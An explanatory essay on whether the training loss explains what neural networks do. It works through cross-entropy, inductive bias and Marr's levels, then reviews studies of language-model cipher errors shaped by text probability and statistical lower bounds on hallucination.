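# Does minimising a loss explain what a trained neural network does?

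## What it means to say that a network minimises a loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, passes it through layers of simple operations that use the weights, and returns an output, such as a label for the image or a guess at the next word. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights, too many to set by hand, so engineers write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower a single number, the loss. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on the training data.

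Engineers know the training procedure completely but know much less about the weights it produces, so an attractive shortcut is to work out which outputs would give the lowest loss and expect the trained network to produce something like them. This kind of loss-based explanation uses the loss, the data and the constraints on the network, but not the network's internal workings. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) defends the approach as a way of finding out where language models will do well or badly. Other researchers study the internal workings of trained networks, and some of them hold that only the computations they find there explain the behaviour. Judging between these views is difficult partly because "the network minimises a loss" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often no evidence for another.

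### Training and the trained network

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by four components: an architecture (the arrangement of operations into which the weights enter), a dataset, a loss and a learning rule. The standard learning rule is gradient descent. The weights start as random draws. At each step the training code computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

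new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. As Simon and colleagues point out, a researcher can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. The outcome is still hard to predict because so many parts interact.

Once training stops, the weights no longer change and the network only maps inputs to outputs. In ordinary use nothing computes a loss, because that requires a target output to compare with the network's output, and a user asking a question does not supply one. Strictly speaking, then, the training procedure lowers the loss, not the trained network it produces.

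For some simple models the phrase is exactly true of the product as well. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, works through linear regression, which predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of others and takes the squared error as its loss. With enough varied data, one setting of the weights has the lowest loss, and a formula gives it directly. Deep networks have no such formula. Their loss is not a single bowl with one lowest point, and they usually have many more weights than the data can pin down. Said of a deep network, "it minimises a loss" may mean any of the following:

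1. Training lowered the loss.
2. The network's outputs are close to those of the ideal minimiser, the function that would reach the lowest possible loss on the training distribution (the probabilities with which inputs and wanted outputs occur in training).
3. Of all the networks with low loss, training arrived at the simplest, or at the one with the smallest weights.
4. The network itself pursues low loss, roughly as a chess player pursues checkmate.

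A training log is enough to establish that the loss went down but little else, since a loss can fall a long way and still be high. The remaining claims imply much more about behaviour and need more support.

### Cross-entropy and the ideal prediction

To say how close a network comes to the ideal minimiser, one has to know what the ideal minimiser would do. For language models there is a precise answer. Given a context such as "The food was", a language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training code looks up the word that actually came next and charges the model minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average cost is the cross-entropy. For a single context, with p(w) the true probability that word w comes next and q(w) the model's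 probability for it,

H(p, q) = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

where the sum runs over all words. Writing log q(w) as log p(w) − log [p(w)/q(w)] splits the sum into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]

The first part is the entropy of the data. It exists because people can continue a sentence in more than one way, and *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that no model's loss can fall below it. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) interprets this divergence as the average number of extra bits needed to encode messages with a code designed for the wrong distribution.

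Suppose that after some context the next word is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A model that predicts exactly 70/30 pays

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.611 nats

on average (a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.693 nats). This is the entropy, and no prediction costs less. A model that predicts 90/10 names the same favourite but pays 0.765 nats. The difference, 0.154 nats, is the divergence. Even a coin-toss prediction of 50/50, at 0.693 nats, beats 90/10. Cross-entropy punishes misplaced confidence heavily, so the ideal minimiser does not bet everything on the likeliest word. It reproduces the frequencies in the data, including the frequencies of whatever errors people make in it.

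The loss over many contexts is the average of the losses on each one, weighted by how often that context occurs. In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) state that the unique minimiser of the cross-entropy is the true next-word distribution for every context that occurs in the training distribution. They add that training can't be expected to reach this optimum in practice, because the optimiser is imperfect, the data are finite and the network can express only some functions. Most language models are limited in this last way because they compress each context into a list of d numbers, where d is smaller than the number of words in the vocabulary. For such models they prove a weaker guarantee: at the minimum, d particular weighted sums of the predicted probabilities match those of the true probabilities, though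 the individual probabilities may still be wrong.

The best possible predictor also depends on how much text the model can see. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) therefore defines a separate best predictor for each context length. A model that sees only the last ten words may predict as well as ten words allow and still have a higher loss than a mediocre model that sees a thousand.

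A small divergence is thus the evidence that a network is close to the ideal minimiser, but it is hard to establish for natural language. Training reports only the sum of entropy and divergence, so a loss of 0.765 nats could come from a perfect predictor of rather unpredictable text or from a poor predictor of easy text. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* concludes that one cannot separate the two without asking humans. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) also treats the divergence as unknown, but offers a partial check. Text generated by an accurate model should be about as unpredictable to the model as real text is, so a large mismatch suggests the model is inaccurate. The loss should also be measured on fresh text, because a long passage may occur only once in the training data, and a network that has memorised it can put nearly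 all its probability on the one word that followed. This lowers the loss on the training data but moves the network away from the true distribution. Experimenters who construct the data know the exact probabilities, which makes the divergence much easier to measure, so some of the cleanest tests of loss-based explanation use artificial tasks.

### What the minimum leaves open

Saunshi and colleagues' result depends on the context occurring in the training distribution. Suppose that, besides the 70/30 context, there is another that never occurs in training. Its weight in the average is zero, so the network's prediction there does not affect the loss. One network might give A a probability of 99% in the unseen context and another might give it 1%, but if both predict 70/30 in the familiar one, both reach the minimum loss of 0.611 nats. A trained network still produces some output in the unseen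 context, since the same weights serve every input, but minimising the loss does not determine what that output is.

Errors on rare inputs barely raise the average loss. If a context makes up one in a million of the training inputs and the network's excess loss there is 5 nats, which is a gross error, the average rises by 0.000005 nats. A network with an excellent average loss can therefore still predict badly in many unusual situations, and users often put language models in such situations.

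Several different functions or networks can fit the same loss equally well, which researchers call underdetermination. Inductive bias is whatever makes training settle on one of them rather than another, and it may come from the architecture, the optimiser, the initial weights or a preference for simple functions. A loss-based explanation of behaviour on unfamiliar inputs has to assume something about inductive bias, even if the assumption is unstated.

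The usual assumption is that training tends to find simple solutions. Something like this can be proved in one idealised limit. Engineers often add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Simon and colleagues note that with infinitesimal weight decay and unlimited training time, training first brings the loss to its final value and then shrinks the overall size of the weights while holding the loss there. Real training runs stop long before that, and small weights are only one possible meaning of "simple". Simon and colleagues list as an open question which precise measure of complexity, if any, deep networks minimise among low-loss functions. To support the claim that training found a simple solution for a particular network, a researcher would have to name the measure of complexity in advance and show that training reached a low value of it when other low-loss solutions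 were available.

In an experiment that Simon and colleagues repeat from a 2019 paper by Chizat and others, a "student" network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a "teacher" with three. When the experimenters multiply the student's output by a small factor (0.1), its weights grow during training and cluster around the three directions that the teacher uses. When the factor is large (30), the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls. The loss function and the data are the same in both cases, but changing this one factor leads to a different kind of internal solution. However, there is a good deal of evidence that networks with different starting weights, and even different architectures, come to represent their inputs in similar ways, though how similar depends on the measure of similarity. Inductive bias is probably regular enough to be worth theorising about, but an explanation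 has to add it to the loss as a separate premise.

To say that a network pursues low loss is a different kind of claim, because it attributes a goal to the network. Good predictions do not establish this, since a network with the right statistics built into its weights will predict well without representing the loss at all. Stronger evidence would be a quantity inside the network that tracks expected loss, such that altering it changes the outputs in the direction that would lower the loss. Behaviour might also provide evidence. A language model that pursued low loss over a whole passage could write bland, repetitive text to make its later words easy to predict, whereas a plain predictor would tend to do this only as much as its training text does. (The related claim that agents trained by reinforcement pursue reward raises separate problems.) McCoy and colleagues rely heavily on the training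 objective but are careful about what they attribute to the models. They analyse language models as if these combined a prior probability with a likelihood, and state in a footnote that they do not claim the models actually compute either.

### Levels of analysis

In that footnote McCoy and colleagues place their analysis at the "computational level", one of three levels that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished for studying information-processing systems. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical or software medium that carries out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates them with human language. At the computational level, scholars disagree over whether language serves to structure thought or to communicate.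 At the algorithmic level, one might propose that the mind builds syntax trees, and at the implementation level, one might ask what working memory allows.

We have to hypothesise a person's goal, whereas engineers write down a neural network's loss, but the loss alone does not settle what function the trained network computes. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that one can apply Marr's levels to the learning process or to the trained network. For the learning process, the loss or reward belongs at the top level, the learning algorithm in the middle, and choices such as the architecture and optimiser at the bottom. For the trained network, the top level is the function that this particular network computes.

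Rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, is the method that most loss-based explanations follow. It explains behaviour as a good response to a problem, and characterises the problem by three factors. McCoy and colleagues match each to a feature of machine learning:

| Anderson's factor | Counterpart in machine learning | For a standard language model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Training task | Predicting the next word |
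| Environment | Training distribution | Text from the Internet |
| Computational limits | Architecture | A Transformer, the usual network design for language |

An example from biology shows how such reasoning works. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and must find them again months later, while the related scrub jays depend much less on stored food. One can predict without examining the birds' brains that nutcrackers have better spatial memory, and experiments confirm it.

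One known weakness of the method is that many language models are trained further after next-word prediction, so they have more than one training goal. McCoy and colleagues set the later phase aside because it is much shorter. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a deeper objection from cognitive scientists who model the mind with neural networks, which is that many aspects of behaviour may have no functional explanation. It also describes resource-rational analysis, an attempt to carry optimisation down a level by working out which procedure, and not only which answer, would be best for a system with limited resources. An example is working out how many words a language model should generate before it commits to an answer.

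Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by finding the internal components and computations that cause it. Its typical finding is a circuit, a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation.

### Predicting and explaining

A loss-based account can predict a behaviour without explaining it. The clearest example is the loss itself. Within a family of architectures, the final loss on test data follows a power law in the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network, and engineers can use such scaling laws to predict the loss of a large model from smaller ones. But Simon and colleagues write that we "still do not know" why the law holds or what fixes its exponents.

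Researchers have begun to explain a regularity in how networks train. When gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, the sharpest curvature of the loss surface around the current weights typically rises during training and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It plateaus there because, in a direction with more curvature than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the one before, and the growing oscillations push the weights back towards flatter regions. The initial rise still lacks a quantitative explanation for realistic networks. For the plateau, researchers can say what would happen with a different learning rate and why, which they could not do from a curve fitted to past measurements.

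A loss-based explanation should meet a similar standard, although philosophers disagree about what else an explanation requires. It should identify which feature of the loss, the data or the architecture is responsible for the behaviour, and how the behaviour would change if that feature were different. The prediction that a language model will make more mistakes on unusual text meets this standard only if the mistakes follow the probabilities in the training data and not just the difficulty of the text, since almost any system would make more mistakes on difficult text.

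## Predicting language-model errors from next-word prediction

To find out whether a model errs because a text is improbable or because it is difficult, researchers need tasks that stay equally difficult while the probabilities change. Shift ciphers come close. The writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and the reader counts back the same number. Because this procedure works for every shift and every message, we would expect a person who can decode one message to decode the next about as well, even if it decodes to nonsense. McCoy and colleagues expected language models to behave differently, and in *Embers of Autoregression* they tested this on eleven tasks, including shift ciphers.

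"Autoregression" means predicting each word from the words before it. The "embers" are traces of that training that still show when people use the model for something else. McCoy and colleagues compare them to human back pain, which we get because our body plan evolved for walking on four legs and we now walk on two. They call their version of rational analysis teleological, from the Greek *telos* (goal), because it begins with the problem that engineers trained the model to solve.

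### The argument from probability

The study makes three predictions, which should hold even for tasks where each input has one right answer. Models will do better on tasks that are common in Internet text than on rare tasks of the same complexity. They will do better when the right answer is probable text. They will sometimes do better when the input is probable text, but this effect should be weaker.

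The argument for the effect of the answer's probability uses Bayes' rule. Given an input, the model should choose the output with the highest P(output | input), which is also the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

P(input | output) is the likelihood. For a cipher, it measures how well a proposed message accounts for the encrypted letters. P(output) is the prior, the probability of the message as a piece of text, regardless of the input.

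In rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Given "bjy", an exact decoder assigns "owl" a likelihood of 1 and every other word a likelihood of 0. The prior, which is how probable each word is as text, cannot change this result, because zero times any prior is zero. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives the right answer a likelihood of 0.9 and one wrong answer a likelihood of 0.01. If the two are equally probable as text, the network favours the right answer by 90 to 1. If the wrong answer is more than 90 times as probable as text, the network favours it instead. At 200 times, the scores are 0.9 and 0.01 × 200 = 2, so the wrong answer gets about 69% of the probability that the two share. After "Are they now building a bridge of their", "own" could easily be 200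 times as probable as "owl".

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, explains the effect of task frequency with the same formula. A model that has seen few examples of a cipher will estimate the likelihood poorly. If practice on a common cipher cut the wrong answer's likelihood from 0.01 to 0.0001, that answer would have to be 9,000 times more probable as text than the right one for the two to come out equally probable overall. If a model had learned nothing about how a cipher works, it would treat all messages as about equally compatible with the letters, and the prior alone would determine its answer.

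Rare inputs should also make the likelihood less accurate, but only when the task depends on something the model learned from that particular input. Networks usually perform well on new inputs that resemble their training inputs, so McCoy and colleagues expected input probability to matter less often.

### The tasks and the sentences

Besides shift ciphers, the tasks were reversing a list of words, swapping each article with the word before it, counting, forming acronyms, applying a linear function, multiplying, sorting, converting to and from Pig Latin, using a cipher based on the keyboard, and giving the birthdays of public figures. To test the effect of task frequency, McCoy and colleagues paired common tasks with rare ones that need the same operations. For instance, rot-13 occurs about 60 times as often in Internet text as rot-2 because forum users hide spoilers with it. These frequencies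 come from public collections of web text because OpenAI had not released the tested models' training data.

For the probability of individual sentences they built three sets. The high-probability set consists of 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service. To make the medium set, they used another language model to replace some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length. For the low set, they shuffled the words of the medium sentences and left only the first and last in place. One sentence went through these stages:

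- High: "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- Medium: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- Low: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

The probability estimates came from GPT-2, an older model. When a model decodes an encrypted sentence, the sentence is the output, so comparing the sets shows the effect of output probability. When it encodes the sentence, the same comparison shows the effect of input probability.

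An inability to spell is unlikely to explain why language models failed at ciphers. The models read text in chunks that often span several letters, which could make spelling difficult, but GPT-4 scored 99.9% on a spelling test of 1,000 words.

### What GPT-4 got right and wrong

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly with prompts that simply asked for an answer. The GPT-4 figures are now out of date, but they show how large the effects could be.

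| What varied | Task | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Output | Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |
| Task | Encoding in a common or rare variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Task | Acronyms from first or second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Alphabetical or reverse alphabetical sorting | 80% | 32% |
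| Input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Birthdays of public figures | 99% | 23% |

The variants of Pig Latin differ only in the syllable added to words that begin with a vowel ("and" becomes "andway", "anday" or "andhay"), so one is unlikely to be much more complex than another. GPT-4 was much better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, and web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. For numbers, ascending and descending order occur about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending, so reversing an order is not difficult in itself.

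The results for ciphers were more mixed. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, both of which are common in tutorials, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty cannot explain that gap, and frequency alone cannot explain all the results. A shift of 13 (rot-13) is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

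Input probability had a weaker effect, as predicted. It made no significant difference to GPT-4 in reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms, and in counting, a few small effects were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The large effect for birthdays is unsurprising, since a date of birth can't be worked out from a name and has to be learned in training. Rot-13 offers a more telling comparison, because encoding and decoding are the same operation (two shifts of 13 return every letter to where it started). Yet GPT-4 scored 51% when the output was ordinary English and 21% when it was cipher text.

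The errors are better evidence than the scores, because the Bayesian argument predicts which mistakes a model will make. McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with an unlikely word of similar spelling, then encrypted the result in rot-13. When decoding, both models gave the expected word more often than the correct one. GPT-4, for example, turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own". On rot-10, a rare cipher, its answers bore almost no relation to the input. It decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. One would expect famous quotations when the likelihood provides almost no guidance and the prior determines the answer.

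A preference for common text cannot explain every error. On rot-2, GPT-4 replaced "This decision was influenced by" with "This decryption was engineered by", although "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". The word probably came from the instructions, which mentioned ciphers. A next-word predictor should assign higher probability to words related to the preceding text, but then the relevant prior depends on the whole prompt, and word frequency in web text is only a rough guide to it.

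For the 2024 journal version, McCoy and colleagues added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Output probability had a significant effect in all but two combinations of model and task, and in one of those two, Gemini scored zero throughout. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method than the others, but its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13.

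### Why the prediction needs an imperfect network

If every solution given for an encrypted message in the training text were correct, the ideal minimiser would show no such effects. The true next-word distribution would give the correct solution a probability of 1, however odd it is as English, and the ideal minimiser would match that distribution. It would decode "owl" as reliably as "own", and rot-2 as reliably as rot-13.

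The errors therefore follow from the loss only if we add a premise about how real training falls short of the lowest possible loss, namely that the network learns the probabilities of English sentences well and the rules of rare ciphers badly. This premise is reasonable, because almost every passage in the training data gives practice in ordinary English and very few give practice in rot-2. But a network could fall short in other ways. Given an unfamiliar cipher, it might output random letters or copy its input, and its average loss would hardly differ from that of a network that answers with Shakespeare.

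Real text also contains mistakes. If people who encrypt messages sometimes mistype a letter, "bjy" after "a bridge of their" may well be a slip for "bja", and even the ideal minimiser would give "own" some probability. Such slips might explain some one-letter corrections in rot-13, but they could hardly explain Hamlet in rot-10. The encrypted forms of the shuffled sentences probably never occur in training, so saying anything about them also requires assuming that the network extends what it learned from ordinary messages to strange ones, at least roughly.

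The name "embers of autoregression" suggests a more specific cause than the argument supports. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. Predicting words from left to right is not essential to either effect. The researchers also did not change the training objective or data in their experiments. They compared accuracy with estimated frequencies, controlling statistically for factors such as length, so the evidence that these frequencies cause the errors is indirect. It is still fairly strong because of the sorting control and the detailed pattern of mistakes.

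McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks and examples are harder for language models than others, not that any are impossible. They could therefore use plain prompts, even though asking a model to work step by step often raises its accuracy, because the comparison is fair as long as both conditions use the same prompt. The claim is also hard to refute with a better model, because a score of 100% in both conditions would not count against it. They set aside the training that follows next-word prediction, but even a short phase of such training could change behaviour a great deal. They soon had a chance to examine a model in which that phase was very different, OpenAI's o1.

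### What changed with a reasoning model

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their study on the September 2024 preview of o1 and found that it was still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and the same trend appeared in Pig Latin, article swapping and reversal. OpenAI hid the chain of thought but reported its length, which tended to be greater when the answer was improbable.

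Task frequency had a considerably smaller effect on o1. Across five pairs of tasks, o1 scored about as well on the rare version as on the common one. Some of these scores were close to 100%, which could conceal a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word to be sorted began with "i", o1 was again clearly better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. It decoded rot-12 about as well as rot-13 when the messages were probable, but did worse on rot-12 when they were less probable. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but used far more steps for the second letters. For Pig Latin and linear functions, neither accuracy nor the length of the reasoning differed much between the common and the rare version.

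McCoy and colleagues regard these results as support for the teleological method. They argue that training for reasoning explains why o1 improved, and that training on next-word prediction explains the errors that remain. They have to infer that o1 had substantial next-word training, because OpenAI did not state this in its documentation. The explanation is plausible, but it would also have fitted a much larger or smaller improvement. Without an estimate of how strongly each phase of training shapes the model, we can use it to predict the direction of an effect but not its size.

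Later cipher tests provide only loose evidence about whether the effects persist. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes an answer in which GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model like o1, decodes two nonsense words with a shift of 3. It gets one right but decodes the other as "ranker" instead of "rakibo". This looks very much like a pull towards real words, although one answer cannot show how common the error is. *CipherBank* (2025) found frequent errors on names in every model it tested, at least on two of its more complex ciphers. Names are harder to guess from context than most words, so this also fits the argument, but we would expect it under almost any explanation.

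The strength of the effect in the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 is therefore still unknown, and the o1 figures may not apply to them. If a newer model decodes every message correctly, its accuracy can't reveal an effect of probability, but the length of its reasoning might.

### Separating probability, memory and step-by-step work

Besides task frequency and answer probability, a cipher could be hard because a model working through the letters might lose count. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, designed an experiment to separate these causes. They used seven-letter strings in five groups, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", encrypted them with all 25 shifts, and showed GPT-4 how to decode one letter at a time. Its accuracy averaged 32%, whereas without the written steps it scored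 zero on most shifts. When they replaced the letters with numbers, turning the task into the equivalent arithmetic, GPT-4 was nearly perfect.

Each possible cause should produce a different pattern of accuracy across the shifts. A model that applied the rule exactly would score 100% at every shift. One that relied on memory would do best on the ciphers that appeared most often in its training data, above all rot-13. One that counted through the alphabet and occasionally slipped would do worse the more steps it had to take. Because the alphabet wraps round, a model can decode a shift of 25 by going forward one place instead of back 25, so a shift of n needs only the smaller of n and 26 − n steps, which is largest at 13. Memory and miscounting therefore lead to opposite predictions for rot-13.

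GPT-4 showed signs of both. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as expected from miscounting, but it also jumped at 13. Accuracy also ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the probability of the answer. Each of these factors was significant in a statistical model that included them all. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 behaved similarly.

The written steps show the influence of the prior unusually clearly, because one can compare the letters GPT-4 worked out with the word it finally gave. With a shift of 4, it got at least one letter wrong for 74 of 100 common words, but still gave the right word for 34 of those. It also got at least one letter wrong for 79 of 100 nonsense strings, and gave the right final answer for only one of those. For the other 21 strings, it wrote every letter correctly, one per line, but still gave a wrong final answer for 14.

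Prabhakar and colleagues studied only behaviour, so the counting and the memory are inferences about the mechanism. If these inferences are right, someone who knew the mechanism could have predicted errors that the argument from next-word prediction gives no reason to expect. One is the decline in accuracy from a shift of 1 to a shift of 12. Another is that when GPT-4 got a letter wrong with shifts between 20 and 23, it often moved the correct number of places in the wrong direction. This would make sense if GPT-4 can count either way and sometimes confuses the two directions. Miscounting might also help to explain why the 2023 version of GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with the more common 13, although it wrote out no steps in that experiment.

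A researcher who knew only how the network shifts letters, however, would expect it to be equally accurate on "mariner" and "xcbrouw". To predict the difference, the researcher would also have to find out how the network combines the decoded letters with its expectations about words. That knowledge could in principle be used to replace the invented 0.9 and 0.01 in the Bayesian argument with actual values, and so to calculate when a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one. Behavioural experiments can recover part of this. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to identify which shift produced a string of random letters. No shift is more plausible than any other, so a consistent preference for one of them would come from the model's prior.

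A complete account of the mechanism might show that the network converts cipher text directly into English for a shift of 13 (rot-13) but not for a shift of 12. To explain this difference, a researcher would still have to look at the training data, which contains years of forum posts with spoilers hidden in rot-13.

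## Explaining false statements by language models

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods without expressing any doubt, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

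The loss-based explanation of wrong birthdays depends on how little the training data contain about most people. The tendency to produce probable text, which explained many of the cipher errors, explains little here because no date is far more probable than the rest. Other researchers have looked inside language models for what determines whether they answer a question about someone's birthday or decline to answer.

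Minimising the loss does not by itself produce false statements. If the training text contained none, neither the ideal minimiser nor a network that only recited memorised passages would produce any. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, a model that always answered "I don't know" would also avoid errors, though it would predict text very badly. Their argument is about networks that have learned from limited data and give some probability to sentences they have never seen.

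### Why low loss leads to calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) extends this idea to generated text. It defines a model as calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with the same probability in real text.

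The 2025 argument requires only a weaker condition. Let T be the set of statements to which the model assigns a probability above some threshold. Let p̂(T) be the share of the model's output that falls in T, and p(T) the share of real text that does. The miscalibration, δ, is the absolute difference between p̂(T) and p(T).

Suppose 60% of the model's output falls in T but only 50% of real text does. We can multiply the probability of every statement in T by a factor s and then rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The cross-entropy becomes

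L(s) = constant − p(T) log s + log [s p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T)]

and its slope at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), here 0.1. A positive slope means that making s slightly smaller would lower the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. At a minimum the slope is zero, and so is δ. This holds if the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment. The loss in the derivation is also the average over the true distribution, so a network that has memorised its training text need not be calibrated.

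Calibration is much easier to achieve than accuracy. A forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated, and a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero. There is some direct evidence that next-word training produces calibrated models. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala caution that this differs from calibration over freely generated statements, which their theorem requires.

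### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues connect errors in generated text to a simpler task, which is to label statements as valid or invalid. Half the statements in this task are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and the other half come at random from the set of plausible errors. Any language model can do the task if we count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

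error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ uses the same threshold.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is true and 364 are false. Each probability is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. Its only mistake is the true date, but true statements make up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is only slightly higher.

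If the same model always answered "I don't know", it would make no errors. If real text always gave the date, δ would then be 1 and the lower bound on the error rate would fall below zero, so the bound would allow an error rate of zero. A model can therefore avoid errors on facts it can't know, but only by departing from the distribution that next-word training rewards it for matching.

The inequality also applies when the data are sufficient but the model is unsuitable. A model that predicts each word from the previous two cannot tell whether "was completely out of" refers to a man or a woman. It will therefore choose wrongly between "his mind" and "her mind" at least half the time, however much text it has seen. Modern networks learn the patterns of grammar and spelling well, so on this account, they should make few errors there.

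### Facts that appear once

For facts without a pattern, the misclassification rate depends on how many of them were missing from the training data. We can estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Say a collection has 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 do not give that person's birthday. So we can expect about 20% of new birthday statements to be about people whose birthdays are not in the collection.

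A calibrated model must leave roughly this much probability for birthdays it has not seen. It has no way to tell which dates are right, so nearly all of that probability goes to false ones. This is why Kalai and Vempala find that the rate of hallucination is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The later version allows for questions and for "I don't know". With N training examples, a fraction sr of them being facts that appear once, the bound is

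error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%, taking |E| as the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays with sr = 20% and δ = 0, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, because the third term is still large. A billion examples guarantee about 19%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above sr, so no theorem of this kind could prove a much higher minimum.

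The result rests on several assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution and contain no falsehoods.
- Each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the answers to other questions, and there is only one way to write it. "I don't know" also counts as valid.
- Users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data.
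- The model is a base model, which means a network after next-word training and before any further training (post-training). Post-training can make δ large, and the bound then guarantees little or nothing.

The first and third assumptions are unrealistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect that relaxing them would usually produce more errors. Relaxing the second could produce fewer errors. People's nationalities, for instance, are far from random given their names, so a model could correctly guess many that it had never seen, and counting the facts that appear once would overstate its errors.

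### Disputes about the bound

Kalai and Vempala's original theorem has a similar condition, called regularity. In its simplest form, it requires all statements absent from the training data to have, on average, an equal chance of being true. According to *Innovation* (2026), without this condition the error term grows with the size of the training set, and the bound becomes vacuous once the number of training documents exceeds roughly the ratio of unseen candidate statements to true ones. This may hardly matter for sentences about who ate what, where and when, because they have so many false possibilities, but it could matter a great deal for questions with few possible answers. *Innovation* also derives new lower bounds, so it narrows the original argument without rejecting its conclusion.

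References to books and articles are harder to explain this way, as Kalai and Vempala themselves pointed out. Authors, publishers and libraries list most publications many times, so few references should appear only once, yet language models often invent them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reply that this does not contradict a lower bound, and suggest that neural networks may be poor at storing such information. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves the count of rare facts unable to explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Blaming a poor model explains little unless someone specifies what is poor about it, because a poor model could cause almost any error.

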